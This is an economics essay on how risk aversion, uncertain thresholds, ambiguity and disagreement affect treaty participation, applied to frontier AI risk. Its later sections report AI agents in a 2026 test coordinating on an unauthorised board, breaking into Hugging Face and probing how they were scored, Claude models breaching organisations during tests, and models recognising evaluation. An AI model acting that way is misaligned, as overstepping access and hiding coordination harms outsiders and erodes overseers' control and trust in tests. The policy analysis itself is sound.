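Economists call spending that reduces the size of a possible loss self-insurance, and spending that reduces its probability self-protection. Sprinklers are self-insurance against fire, and replacing faulty wiring is self-protection. *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments* draws on work by Ehrlich and Becker (1972), who introduced the distinction. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that greater risk aversion leads to more self-insurance but not necessarily to more self-protection.

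Suppose a country loses D if a catastrophe happens, which has probability π, and loses nothing otherwise. The variance of its loss is π(1 − π)D², which is largest when π is one half. Reducing π therefore lowers the variance when π is below one half, but raises it when π is above one half, because the outcome becomes harder to predict. If D is 40, cutting the probability from 20 to 10 percent lowers the variance from 256 to 144, while cutting it from 80 to 70 percent raises the variance from 256 to 336. If a country cares only about the average and variance of its loss, becoming more cautious would make it value a small cut in π more when π is below one half and less when π is above it.

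For most kinds of risk aversion, one half is only a rough guide. Variance treats good and bad surprises alike, whereas cautious countries mind the bad ones more. With constant absolute risk aversion, the uncertain loss is as bad as a certain loss of

ln[1 + π × (exp(A × D) − 1)] / A.

From this we can calculate the most a country would pay to reduce the chance of losing 40 by ten percentage points:

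| Chance of catastrophe falls | Risk-neutral | A = 0.05 | A = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 40% | 4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| From 40% to 30% | 4 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| From 30% to 20% | 4 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| From 20% to 10% | 4 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| From 10% to zero | 4 | 9.9 | 21.4 |

At A = 0.05, a cautious country values a small cut in the chance of catastrophe more than a risk-neutral country does only if that chance is below about 34 percent. At A = 0.12, the cutoff is 20 percent. Hofmann's *Self‐Insurance, Self‐Protection, and Saving* reports the same pattern in standard one-period models, where a more risk-averse person buys more self-protection only if the loss is improbable enough. It finds that the pattern also holds for people who can save.

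This is because prevention costs something whether or not it works. If the catastrophe happens anyway, that cost leaves the country even poorer, just when extra income would be worth most to it. Caution therefore makes a country keen to eliminate a small risk but fairly indifferent to reducing a large one.

### Activity that raises the odds

Suppose each unit of activity in the five-country treaty game adds ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that costs every country 40. The average harm per unit is still 4 and the activity is still worth 10, so if countries are risk-neutral, three of them sign, as before.

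At A = 0.05, three countries still sign. A pair facing three active outsiders could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 30 percent by stopping. That reduction is worth about 7.3 to each, compared with 8 if they were risk-neutral, so caution makes the pair less willing to act. With fixed odds, caution made small groups more willing to act, which allowed a third country to leave.

At A = 0.12, three countries would no longer stop if the other two carried on, because lowering the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 20 percent is worth only 7.4 to each of them. But if all five have stopped, none wants to be the first to resume, because it would gain 10 but create a 10 percent risk that it would give up 21.4 to avoid. The full treaty is therefore stable, and the total payoff is zero, the best possible. With fixed odds, equally cautious countries ended up with two signatories and a total payoff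 of −38.5.

A treaty would still be useful here. If the other four countries are active, one country that stops alone only reduces the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 40 percent, which is worth 1.8, so it carries on too. Everyone stopping and everyone carrying on are both stable, so countries that are carrying on need a way to stop together.

Nkuiya and colleagues also find that participation can rise when the risk depends on what countries do. Their model has two periods, and more pollution in the first makes a jump in environmental damage more likely. Full cooperation is possible only if the chance of the jump depends on pollution, and a large enough jump can produce treaties with many more members than the usual two or three. If countries can join or leave between the periods, they pollute less in the first period and more in the second than they would if membership were fixed.

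The five-country result depends on a single country being able to do itself serious harm. A unit of activity worth 10 can cause that country a loss of 40. The fixed-odds model rules this out by assuming that b_H is below c. At A = 0.05, a country would give up 9.9 to avoid a one in ten chance of losing 40. This is slightly less than the 10 it gains from the activity, so the risk doesn't deter it and the full treaty fails.

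Governments might also treat some level of damage as a limit they must not exceed, even if nothing abrupt happens there. İriş and Tavoni (2016), in *Tipping points and loss aversion in international environmental agreements*, model countries that are loss-averse, meaning they weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. In the model, every country knows what level of damage counts as dangerous. Governments put extra weight on damage in general, and even more once it exceeds that level.

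In this model, concern about the danger level leads countries to emit less both inside and outside the treaty, and the treaty is either the same size or somewhat larger. In Barrett's linear model, countries that perceive more harm form smaller treaties. The results differ because payoffs here are curved. The result is weaker when countries differ, because the members are then mostly the countries that worry more about the danger level. If enough countries don't worry about it at all, the treaty can be smaller than it would be without the concern. In some cases no treaty forms, and in others several treaty sizes are stable.

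### A known threshold

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) studies treaties in the case where the chance of catastrophe drops from one to zero once effort passes a threshold.

His main example has 20 countries. Each unit of emissions that any country cuts is worth 1 to every country, because it slows ordinary climate change, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. If total cuts fall short of 600, a catastrophe costs every country X.

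Ignoring the catastrophe, a country acting alone would cut 1 unit, and all 20 acting together would cut 20 each. Reaching 600 requires 30 each. What happens depends on how bad the catastrophe is:

- If X is below 50, avoiding it isn't worth the expense, even for all the countries together.
- If X is between 50 and 420.5, countries would be better off avoiding it, but each would rather leave the work to the others. When all 20 cut 30 units, each gets a payoff of 150. A country that dropped back to 1 unit would get 570.5 − X, which is more than 150.
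- If X is above 420.5, a country that dropped back would lose more from the catastrophe than it saved, so it does its share as long as the others do theirs.

In the last case, countries face a coordination problem rather than a free-rider problem. They all want to avoid the catastrophe, and each needs only to be confident that the others will contribute. A treaty is very good at providing that confidence, and Barrett shows that one with all 20 countries is stable, because a country that left would end up cutting more. When X is 1,000, for example, each member cuts 30 units. If one country left, the other 19 would cut only about 29 each, because they know that the leaver would cut up to about 46 itself rather than let the catastrophe happen.

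In the middle case, Barrett finds that no treaty avoids the catastrophe with these numbers. Three countries sign and cut 3 units each while the other 17 cut 1 each, for a total of 26 when 600 is needed. A higher threshold only slightly improves countries' chance of enforcing cooperation in this middle range. With a threshold of 4,000, the middle range runs from 16,200 to about 19,800, and a treaty can avoid the catastrophe only if X lies within a band 10 wide.

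The middle range exists only because cutting emissions also slows ordinary climate change. A country that doesn't make its share of the cuts still gets this benefit from everyone else's, so it has less to lose. If the only benefit of the cuts were preventing the catastrophe, countries could coordinate whenever the catastrophe was worth avoiding.

In Barrett's model, uncertainty about X, the damage from a catastrophe, makes no difference because countries are risk-neutral and respond only to the average damage. He gives the Y2K computer bug as a case in which everyone knew the threshold (the date) but nobody knew how bad the damage would be. If countries were risk-averse, uncertainty about X would make coordination easier, because a country would avoid the uncertain loss by doing its share when the others did theirs, but would be sure to face it if it did less. In Boucher and Bramoullé's model,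 by contrast, signatories remain exposed to an uncertain harm from outsiders, and uncertainty about its size can drive members away.

### An unknown threshold

Uncertainty about where the threshold lies harms cooperation much more. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 550 to 650 with equal probability. A country that cuts one unit less then makes the catastrophe only one percentage point more likely, instead of bringing it on by itself.

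To be safe, the 20 countries now need to cut 650 units, or 32.5 each. The last unit costs a country 32.5 and brings it 1 from slower climate change, so the country will make it only if a one-point lower chance of catastrophe is worth at least 31.5. That requires X to be at least 3,150. For the countries together, removing all the risk is worthwhile once X reaches 78. The same calculation for other ranges gives:

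| Where the threshold could be | X at which removing all risk is best for everyone together | X at which each country would do its share |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 421 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 3,150 |
| 500 to 700 | 150 | 6,800 |

As uncertainty increases, countries have a much larger range of catastrophes that they would all like to avoid but won't.

Barrett reports much higher figures in the last column, including 8,703 for a threshold between 590 and 610, but they don't seem to follow from his payoffs. If X were 1,000, a country that cut back to 1 unit would save about 465 in costs and lose more than 1,000. His conclusion that an uncertain threshold brings back free-riding is still right, but a little uncertainty does less harm than his figures imply.

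Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine programmed to set off a catastrophe at a stated concentration of greenhouse gases would solve the problem. Each country would know exactly when its own emissions would cause a catastrophe, though its wish to avoid one would be no stronger than before. It is doubtful that anyone could identify such a point for AI.

The economist Martin Weitzman concluded that the expected benefit of cutting emissions is infinite if the worst climate outcomes are bad enough and not too improbable, and people are sufficiently averse to them. Barrett points out that each country should then do everything it can on its own, so no treaty would be needed. The countries in Barrett's own model are risk-neutral, and for them it makes little difference whether extreme thresholds are rare or fairly common.

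### Thresholds in the laboratory

Several experiments have tested this theory with real money. In one by Milinski and colleagues, which Barrett describes, groups of six students received €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group paid in at least €120, the players kept what they had left. If not, each had a 90 percent chance of losing all of it. Each player would keep €20 if everyone paid €2 a round, but could expect only €4 if nobody paid. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached €120.

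Barrett blames the rule against communication. He calculates that if the six players could form a treaty and one of them left, the other five would pay in €84 in total. The leaver would then do best to pay the missing €36 and keep only €4, so nobody would leave.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) let players communicate and varied how much the players knew about the threshold. 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of five treatments. Each player could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every group member €0.05, and every member lost €15 if the group's total fell short of the threshold. After five practice rounds, the students played once for real, first proposing a target for the group and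 pledging a contribution, neither of which was binding.

The theory predicts a sharp dividing line. When a group is just below the top of the possible range, one more expensive chip costs its contributor €0.95 after the €0.05 return, and it lowers the chance of losing €15 by one divided by the width of the range. That is worth paying for only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The average threshold was 150 chips in every treatment:

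| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second treatment, the six groups that didn't contribute enough to be certain of avoiding the loss still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. In the last three, every group suffered the loss, and only one group in the widest range had any chance of escaping it, at 7 percent. If all the players in that treatment had contributed every chip, each would have finished with €30, compared with €20 if they had all contributed only the cheap chips.

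The change between the second and third treatments is the most convincing part of the result, because the range grew by only ten chips and the average stayed the same. But the theory predicts that selfish players will contribute nothing beyond the dividing line, and many students contributed ten chips or more. The cheap chips may explain much of this, since a player could contribute all ten of them for €1.

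In a 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the size of the loss didn't affect cooperation, while uncertainty about the location of the threshold made it collapse. This agrees with Barrett's model. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* also reviews experiments on shared resources that collapse if people take too much, and reports that players take more when they don't know the limit.

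### Evidence that arrives halfway

Better science could in principle narrow the range of possible thresholds while there is still time to act. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, in 40 groups of six. In a game much like Milinski's, each player started with $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. A group that missed the threshold lost 90 percent of its members' remaining money.

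In the first treatment, players knew that the threshold was $120. In the other three, they knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Players in one of these three treatments learned nothing more. In the other two, an unexpected warning before round six narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132. Players made proposals and pledges before rounds one and six.

| What players knew | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
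|---|---|---|
| Exact threshold | $119 | 90% |
| Wide range throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Warning, $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Warning, $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning didn't help. The more precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. It also came with a higher chance of avoiding the loss, 61 percent instead of 42, but with only ten groups per treatment that difference could be due to luck. People in the treatment with a known threshold took part after the others, so they weren't randomly assigned, although they were similar in age and sex.

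Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups contributed the $132 that would have made them safe. The average contribution was close to $20 per player, and $22 each would have been enough. If all six players had contributed $20, another $2 from each would cut the chance of disaster from one half to zero, which is worth far more than $2 to each of them. But a single player who adds $2 lowers the chance by only about eight percentage points, which is worth about $1.50 to someone with $20 left. A selfish player would therefore stop short of the safe amount, as a country would in Barrett's model.

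Uncertainty harmed cooperation less in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment than in Barrett and Dannenberg's. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a group of selfish players facing the wide range would contribute about $11, but the actual groups contributed $101. This may be because the game had ten rounds, so players could see whether others were contributing and respond. Countries can do the same if they can observe one another's effort.

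### An experiment on joining

These threshold experiments measure effort, but players don't decide whether to sign an agreement. *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* (Burger and Kolstad, 2009) lets players choose whether to join a coalition. Its game has no threshold, and players can't affect the odds, so it is closer to the public good version of the linear treaty model.

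Eighty students at the University of California, Santa Barbara played in eight sessions of ten people. In each period, a player put all their tokens into either a private investment, which returned 1 per token, or a public one, which returned 0.3 per token to every player in half the sessions and 0.6 in the other half. In some treatments, players could first join a coalition, which then voted on where to put all its members' tokens. When the public return was uncertain, it was zero with probability one third and 1.5 times its usual value otherwise, so the average was unchanged.

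In theory, four players should join when the return is 0.3, because three aren't enough to make contributing worthwhile for the group. Only two should join when it is 0.6. Without uncertainty, coalitions averaged 3.5 members at a return of 0.3 and 5.1 at 0.6. With uncertainty, the averages were nearly the same, at 3.45 and 5.1.

These students joined more readily when there was more to gain, which fits poorly with the theory of participation as a whole. In the linear model, membership falls as cooperation becomes more valuable, and Boucher and Bramoullé's result about participation relies on the same reasoning. Perhaps the higher return attracted the students, and they didn't think through what would happen if they stayed out.

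But the experiment doesn't directly test Boucher and Bramoullé's prediction. It used a public good, for which they predict that uncertainty raises membership or leaves it unchanged. Also, after joining but before the coalition voted, players learned whether the public investment would pay, as under partial learning, so the coalition never had to choose its effort under uncertainty.

That timing also affects the results on contributions. Burger and Kolstad conclude that uncertainty reduces contributions, and in the coalition treatments the average fell from 48 percent of tokens without uncertainty to about 41 percent with it. But in roughly a third of the periods with uncertainty, players knew that the public investment would pay nothing, and they rarely contributed. In the remaining periods they must have contributed around 60 percent, more than the 48 percent without uncertainty. The treatments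 without coalitions are a better test of caution, because players had to contribute before they knew whether the investment would pay. There the average fell only from 41.1 to 38.9 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### From students to states

In the laboratory, Barrett and Dannenberg could widen the range in which the danger might lie by a few chips, keep everything else the same, and attribute any difference in behaviour to that change, which is impossible with real treaties. They also tested the students on the rules beforehand, so confusion is unlikely to explain the results. If students who can discuss a common danger for a few minutes fail to avoid it because its location is slightly uncertain, governments may well have the same difficulty.

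The numbers are much less informative about states. A range of 10 percent around the threshold was narrow enough for some groups to succeed, but how narrow it must be depends on the size of the loss and the cost of the last chip, both of which the experimenters chose. They also told players that a threshold existed and gave them the exact odds. The players were nearly identical, and their endowment ensured that nobody lost their own money. Governments differ greatly in power, and their leaders have to satisfy voters and companies. States can also spend years investigating their rivals and threaten them with sanctions.

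Some of these differences would make cooperation easier for states and others would make it harder, so we can't assume that governments would simply be less generous than students. Experiments with officials could help a little. *COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts* describes one in which policymakers involved in the 2015 Paris climate conference estimated the probabilities of future warming after seeing the disagreement between climate models in one of three randomly assigned formats. However, it measured how they interpreted uncertain forecasts, and a negotiator who understands a forecast may still prefer that other countries cut emissions instead.

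## When the odds are unknown or disputed

In the five-country example, every country puts the chance of severe harm at one in three and knows that the others do too. For frontier AI, nobody knows the odds of a catastrophe, and informed estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred. Countries therefore need a way to choose without knowing the odds, and a way to act together when they disagree about them.

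### Planning for the worst case

The cautious countries in the earlier models weigh each outcome by its probability, so they cannot handle an urn whose mix of balls is unknown. One rule that needs no probabilities is to pick the option whose worst possible payoff is highest. Economists call this rule maxmin.

In the public bad version, a higher b lowers a signatory's payoff whatever the members do, because every unit of activity in the world does more harm. The worst case is therefore always b_H, and members act as if they were certain that b equals b_H. They stop their activity once k reaches c/b_H.

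In the public good version, making no effort guarantees a net benefit of zero, and the net benefit of contributing is lowest when b is low. Members contribute only if that lowest net benefit is at least zero, which requires k to be at least c/b_L.

With c = 10 and b equal to 3 or 6, the stable treaties are these (the gains assume that b really does average 4):

| Version | Members needed | Signatories | Average gain over no treaty |
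|---|---|---|---|
| Either version, b known to be 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 30 |
| Public bad, worst-case planning | 1.67 | 2 | 20 |
| Public good, worst-case planning | 3.33 | 4 | 40 |

Boucher and Bramoullé derive the same two thresholds for countries that know the odds, but only when q_max is large enough. For worst-case planners, the same thresholds apply however small the stakes are, and whether the chance of severe harm is one in two or one in a million.

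That insensitivity is the main objection to the rule. A country's decision depends entirely on which cases it counts as possible. If someone persuades all five countries that b could be 11, each stops without a treaty, because the harm its own activity does to it could then exceed the 10 it gains. Human extinction would presumably outweigh anything a country could gain from AI, so a government that considered extinction possible and planned only for the worst harm would already have told its developers to stop. None has, so either governments don't plan this way, or they don't count extinction as possible, or they fear something else as much.

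Fear of something other than the harm can cancel this effect. Suppose restraint means paying an unknown amount, between 7 and 13 per unit, instead of giving up an activity of unknown value. The worst case now combines severe harm with the highest payment. Two members acting together would avoid 12 in harm for each unit of effort but pay 13, so they do nothing, and the treaty needs three members again. A government that fears falling behind a rival about as much as it fears a catastrophe is in roughly this position.

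A gentler rule, from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, lets a country narrow the odds to a range and plan for the worst odds within it. Suppose risk-neutral countries know only that the chance of severe harm is between 1 in 6 and 1 in 2. They use 1 in 2 in the public bad version, which makes the average harm 4.5, and 1 in 6 in the public good version, which makes it 3.5. Three countries sign in both versions, as they would if b were 4. If the range runs from 10 to 70 percent, two countries sign in the public bad version and four in the public good version. In this example, uncertainty about the odds changes how many countries sign only when the range is very wide.

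### Ambiguity aversion and new evidence

Maxmin is an extreme form of ambiguity aversion, which means disliking unknown odds more than known ones. Sakamoto (2015), in *Public bads, heterogeneous beliefs, and the value of information*, studies milder forms. Several scientific studies each propose a probability distribution for the harm from pollution, and countries don't know which study is right. Each has its own view of how credible the studies are. In the version that Sakamoto solves explicitly, country i's effort is

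ρ × μ_i + ρ × δ × γ_i × E, where γ_i = α × [σ_u² + (1 + ξ) × σ_i²].

Here μ_i is the country's best estimate of the harm, and E is the world's remaining pollution. The term σ_u² is the risk that would remain even if the country knew which study to trust, and σ_i² is its doubt about which study that is. Risk aversion is α, ambiguity aversion is ξ, and ρ and δ are constants that reflect costs and damage. A country therefore does more if it expects more harm or if it is less sure what to believe. Ambiguity aversion gives extra weight to doubt about which study to trust.

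These countries act alone and have no treaty to join, so the result concerns only effort. The effect is in the same direction as in the worst-case calculation for a public bad, where a group of a given size does more when it doesn't know the odds.

Sakamoto then shows that good evidence can make matters worse. It helps by correcting countries that underestimate the harm and by bringing countries' beliefs closer together. But it also makes countries more confident in their estimates, which leads them to cut pollution less. Suppose two identical countries would each pollute 10 units if they made no effort. Let ρ, δ, ξ and σ_u² all be 1, and α be 0.1. Each country estimates the harm at 2, with a variance of 2 that reflects its doubt about the studies, and cuts 6 units. A new finding, as reliable as their earlier beliefs, then puts the harm at 2.4. Each country raises its estimate to 2.2, the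 variance halves, and each now cuts only about 5.1 units. Total pollution rises from 8 to 9.75 even though the finding was worse than they expected, and by Sakamoto's measure both countries are worse off.

Sakamoto concludes that scientific bodies such as the UN's climate panel should publish assessments only when they have something substantially new to report. He also finds that vague wording can sometimes make everyone better off, but only if countries differ in how confident they are. This second finding assumes that countries never suspect the scientists of being vague on purpose, which is hard to believe. His advice may also fail once countries can sign a treaty, because in the linear treaty game the loss of effort that worries him could lead another country to join.

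Countries may also be unsure what the others will do. Eichberger and Kelsey, in *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, find that this ambiguity may reduce free-riding. A contributor who doesn't trust others to give expects less of the public good to be provided, so its own contribution matters more if the first units are the most valuable. The linear model lacks this effect because a unit of effort is worth b whatever the others do. People may not reason this way, though. *Measuring beliefs and ambiguity attitudes in a public good game* (Eddai 2025) describes an experiment in which players who expected little from their group tended to contribute less themselves. In threshold games, Dannenberg (2015) finds that an uncertain threshold reduces cooperation most when players also don't know the probabilities of its possible values.

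### Countries that disagree

Now suppose each country has a definite belief about the harm, but the beliefs differ. Let b_i be the average harm per unit that country i expects to suffer, and let all countries be risk-neutral.

When a signatory carries out one unit of activity, it gains c, and each member j expects to lose b_j. Members choose their effort to maximise the sum of their payoffs, with each payoff as that member sees it. They therefore stop when the sum of their believed harms exceeds c, and carry on when it is below c. If they all hold the same belief, the sum is kb and the condition is the familiar one. With c = 10:

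| What the members believe | Sum | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 12 | Stop |
| 6 and 3 | 9 | Carry on |
| 3, 3 and 3 | 9 | Carry on |
| 6, 3 and 3 | 12 | Stop |
| 3, 3, 3 and 3 | 12 | Stop |

One worried country can't make up for an unworried partner. In the pair with beliefs of 6 and 3, the worried country expects to gain 2 if both stop, but the other expects to lose 4.

Even if a group would choose to act, some members may prefer to leave. If any departure would end the restraint, a member with belief b_i gives up 10 by staying and avoids an expected harm of k × b_i. In the group with beliefs of 6, 3 and 3, the worried country gains 8 by its own estimate and the other two lose 1 each, so they leave. The worried country could keep them by paying each a little over 1. In general, the members' expected gains add up to k × (the sum of their beliefs − c). This total is positive whenever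 the group would choose to act, so payments between members can then make every member prefer the treaty to having none.

Suppose two of the five countries believe that b is 6 and three believe it is 3. Without payments, the only stable treaty that achieves anything consists of the two worried countries. If instead one country believes b is 6 and four believe it is 3, the four sign and stop, and the worried country stays outside because signing would not change what the others do.

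In this model, agreement about the harm can enlarge the treaty even if the average belief stays the same. In the case with two worried countries, the average belief is 4.2. If all five countries believed that figure, three would sign instead of two. If all five believed the severe case, 6, two would sign, the same number as when they disagreed.

Banerjee and Gravel (2019), in *Contribution to a Public Good under Subjective Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion about consensus when there is no treaty. In their model, contributors act alone and differ in how likely they think it is that their efforts will do much good. The paper's example is Al Gore, who is certain that cutting emissions works, and Donald Trump, who is certain that it doesn't. If the two argue until their probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, the average is unchanged but they are closer to consensus. Banerjee and Gravel prove that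 such a move raises total contributions if both people were already contributing and some conditions on their preferences hold. In the simplest case, the burden of extra effort has to rise at a slowing rate, a condition they call restrictive but not unreasonable.

The result can fail if one of the two contributes nothing. A small rise in that person's belief may not be enough to make them start contributing, while the enthusiast, now less sure, contributes less. This could easily happen in a debate between a government that already restrains its developers and one that sees no reason to.

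Countries with beliefs of 6 and 3 could still sign a conditional agreement. Suppose the worried country is certain the harm is severe and the other is certain it is mild. They could promise to stop only if an agreed test shows the harm is severe. The unworried country expects never to have to stop, and the worried country expects both to stop, so neither has a reason to refuse. Both must trust the test, and it must produce a result before the harm occurs.

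Countries also have reasons to hide what they believe. Suppose three of the five countries privately put the harm at 6. Any two of them can form a stable treaty, so if one convinces the other two that it isn't worried, they will form the treaty without it. By its own estimate, it then gets −8, compared with −18 as a member. A government's public calm about a danger is therefore weak evidence of what its officials think.

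### What would count as evidence about b

People arguing about b, the harm from an additional unit of AI development, cite capability tests, incidents, developers' ratings of their own systems and experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, but these measure different things.

The best-known capability measure comes from METR, a US non-profit that tests AI systems. A system's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts this at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its later Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons, which makes the measure least informative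 about the most capable systems.

We could not calculate b from even a perfect measurement of capability. A system that can work alone for days could do more damage than one that can work for an hour, but it is also worth more to the country that builds it. Capability therefore raises both b and c. The number of countries that sign the treaty depends on c/b, so it stays the same if both double.

Tests may also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that results before release don't reliably predict how systems behave in use, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. According to the report, existing systems in February 2026 could not yet escape human control in a lasting way, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It adds that experts disagree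 about how likely such an escape is.

### The incidents of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed mainly interested in understanding how the test scored them, and less in stealing the answers.

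Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

These incidents are more direct evidence about b than any time horizon is, because they show systems harming outsiders without anyone intending it. Two rival developers had similar failures within a few months, which also makes it more plausible that all developers share the same risk. A shared risk would make restraint more valuable as insurance. The evidence is weak, though, because careless test design could explain both cases, and some companies can be more careless than others.

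It is much less clear how far a contained hacking incident should raise the estimated chance of a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls risks "catastrophic" if they affect roughly a tenth of the world's population. It counts over 1,000 real cases of harm or near-harm in the AI Incident Database, but describes them as individual or local. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is high will notice that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack nobody had asked for, and that their developer took a week to work out what had happened. Those who think the risk is low will focus on the fact that people found and contained the problem, and that engineers can build better barriers. We would need a theory of how small failures become large ones to turn either reading into a probability. A long record of accidents would normally supply that theory, but as Grey and Segerie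 point out, nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it has happened.

### Developers' ratings of their own systems

Leading developers publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities and say when a model crosses one. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic judged that it did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

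A rating like this means that a system could do a certain kind of damage in the wrong hands or without safeguards. It doesn't include how likely that damage is, so a model can be at the highest level while its developer considers the remaining risk small. Each company also sets and applies its own thresholds. A company with a model to sell has a reason to rate it leniently, but may also have a reason to rate it harshly if it wants to look powerful or responsible.

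Grey and Segerie reproduce grades that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, gave seven developers for how well they were preparing for existential risks in the summer of 2025. None got more than a D. The grades are evidence about safeguards, and poor safeguards would raise b, but the grades don't measure how dangerous a system would be without safeguards.

### Experts' probabilities

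Of these sources, only surveys of expert opinion estimate the harm itself. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

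Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, ran a tournament in 2022 for subject experts and for "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. Participants argued with one another for months and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning. By the end they had hardly converged. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't for eight weeks of discussion, with much the same result:

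| Who | What might happen | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power | 5–10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried participants | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | about 20% |
| Unworried participants | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | about 0.1% |

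These figures predate the systems of 2026, and people who study AI safety may have been more willing than others to take part. More recent surveys have asked mainly about timing. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert expects AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in 2050, if it arrives this century. The institute has also warned that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, older estimates of the danger may have assumed progress that was too slow, but faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI will be harmful.

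In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecast needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and that human extinction from AI has neither. Without them, an estimate is a personal judgement expressed as a number. This describes ambiguity well, and it seems right as a criticism of any single figure. But a government can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to put a number on it, because carrying on with development also assumes something about the risk.

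Even a reliable probability of catastrophe would not quite be b, because survey respondents estimate the total risk from all development, whereas a treaty depends on how much risk each additional unit of development adds. If catastrophe is nearly certain once anyone builds a certain kind of system, one country's restraint may achieve little unless the others hold back too.

Setting that aside, we can scale the tournament's medians to the five-country example to see how much the disagreement matters. If 3 percent corresponds to a b of 8, then 0.38 percent corresponds to a b of about 1. At 8, restraint benefits the members of a treaty with only two countries. At 1, a unit of activity worth 10 does only 5 of harm to all five countries together, so they would gain nothing by limiting it. A twofold range was enough to change the size of the treaty in the earlier example. The range between these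 two informed groups spans nearly all of the model's possible outcomes, and the gap between the worried and unworried participants is far wider.

### The case for a high risk and the case for a low one

People who think the risk is very high doubt one of the model's basic conditions, that b is smaller than c. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue that developers grow AI systems by training without being able to specify what the systems will want. They argue that a system much more intelligent than people would pursue goals incompatible with human survival, and that nobody would get a chance to correct the mistake. If they are right, a country that builds such a system harms itself, so a government that believed them would not want to free-ride. The difficulty is persuading governments. Yudkowsky and Soares still want a treaty because they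 think a single builder anywhere is enough to kill everyone.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, raised a similar worry in a November 2026 essay. He wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called for researchers to change course but did not call for them to stop.

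People at the low end doubt the other condition, that nb exceeds c. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, and argue that people can limit what even a very capable system is allowed to do, so auditing, monitoring and ordinary security would contain most accidents. They prefer making society more resilient to restricting who may build AI, which they think would concentrate power in a few hands.

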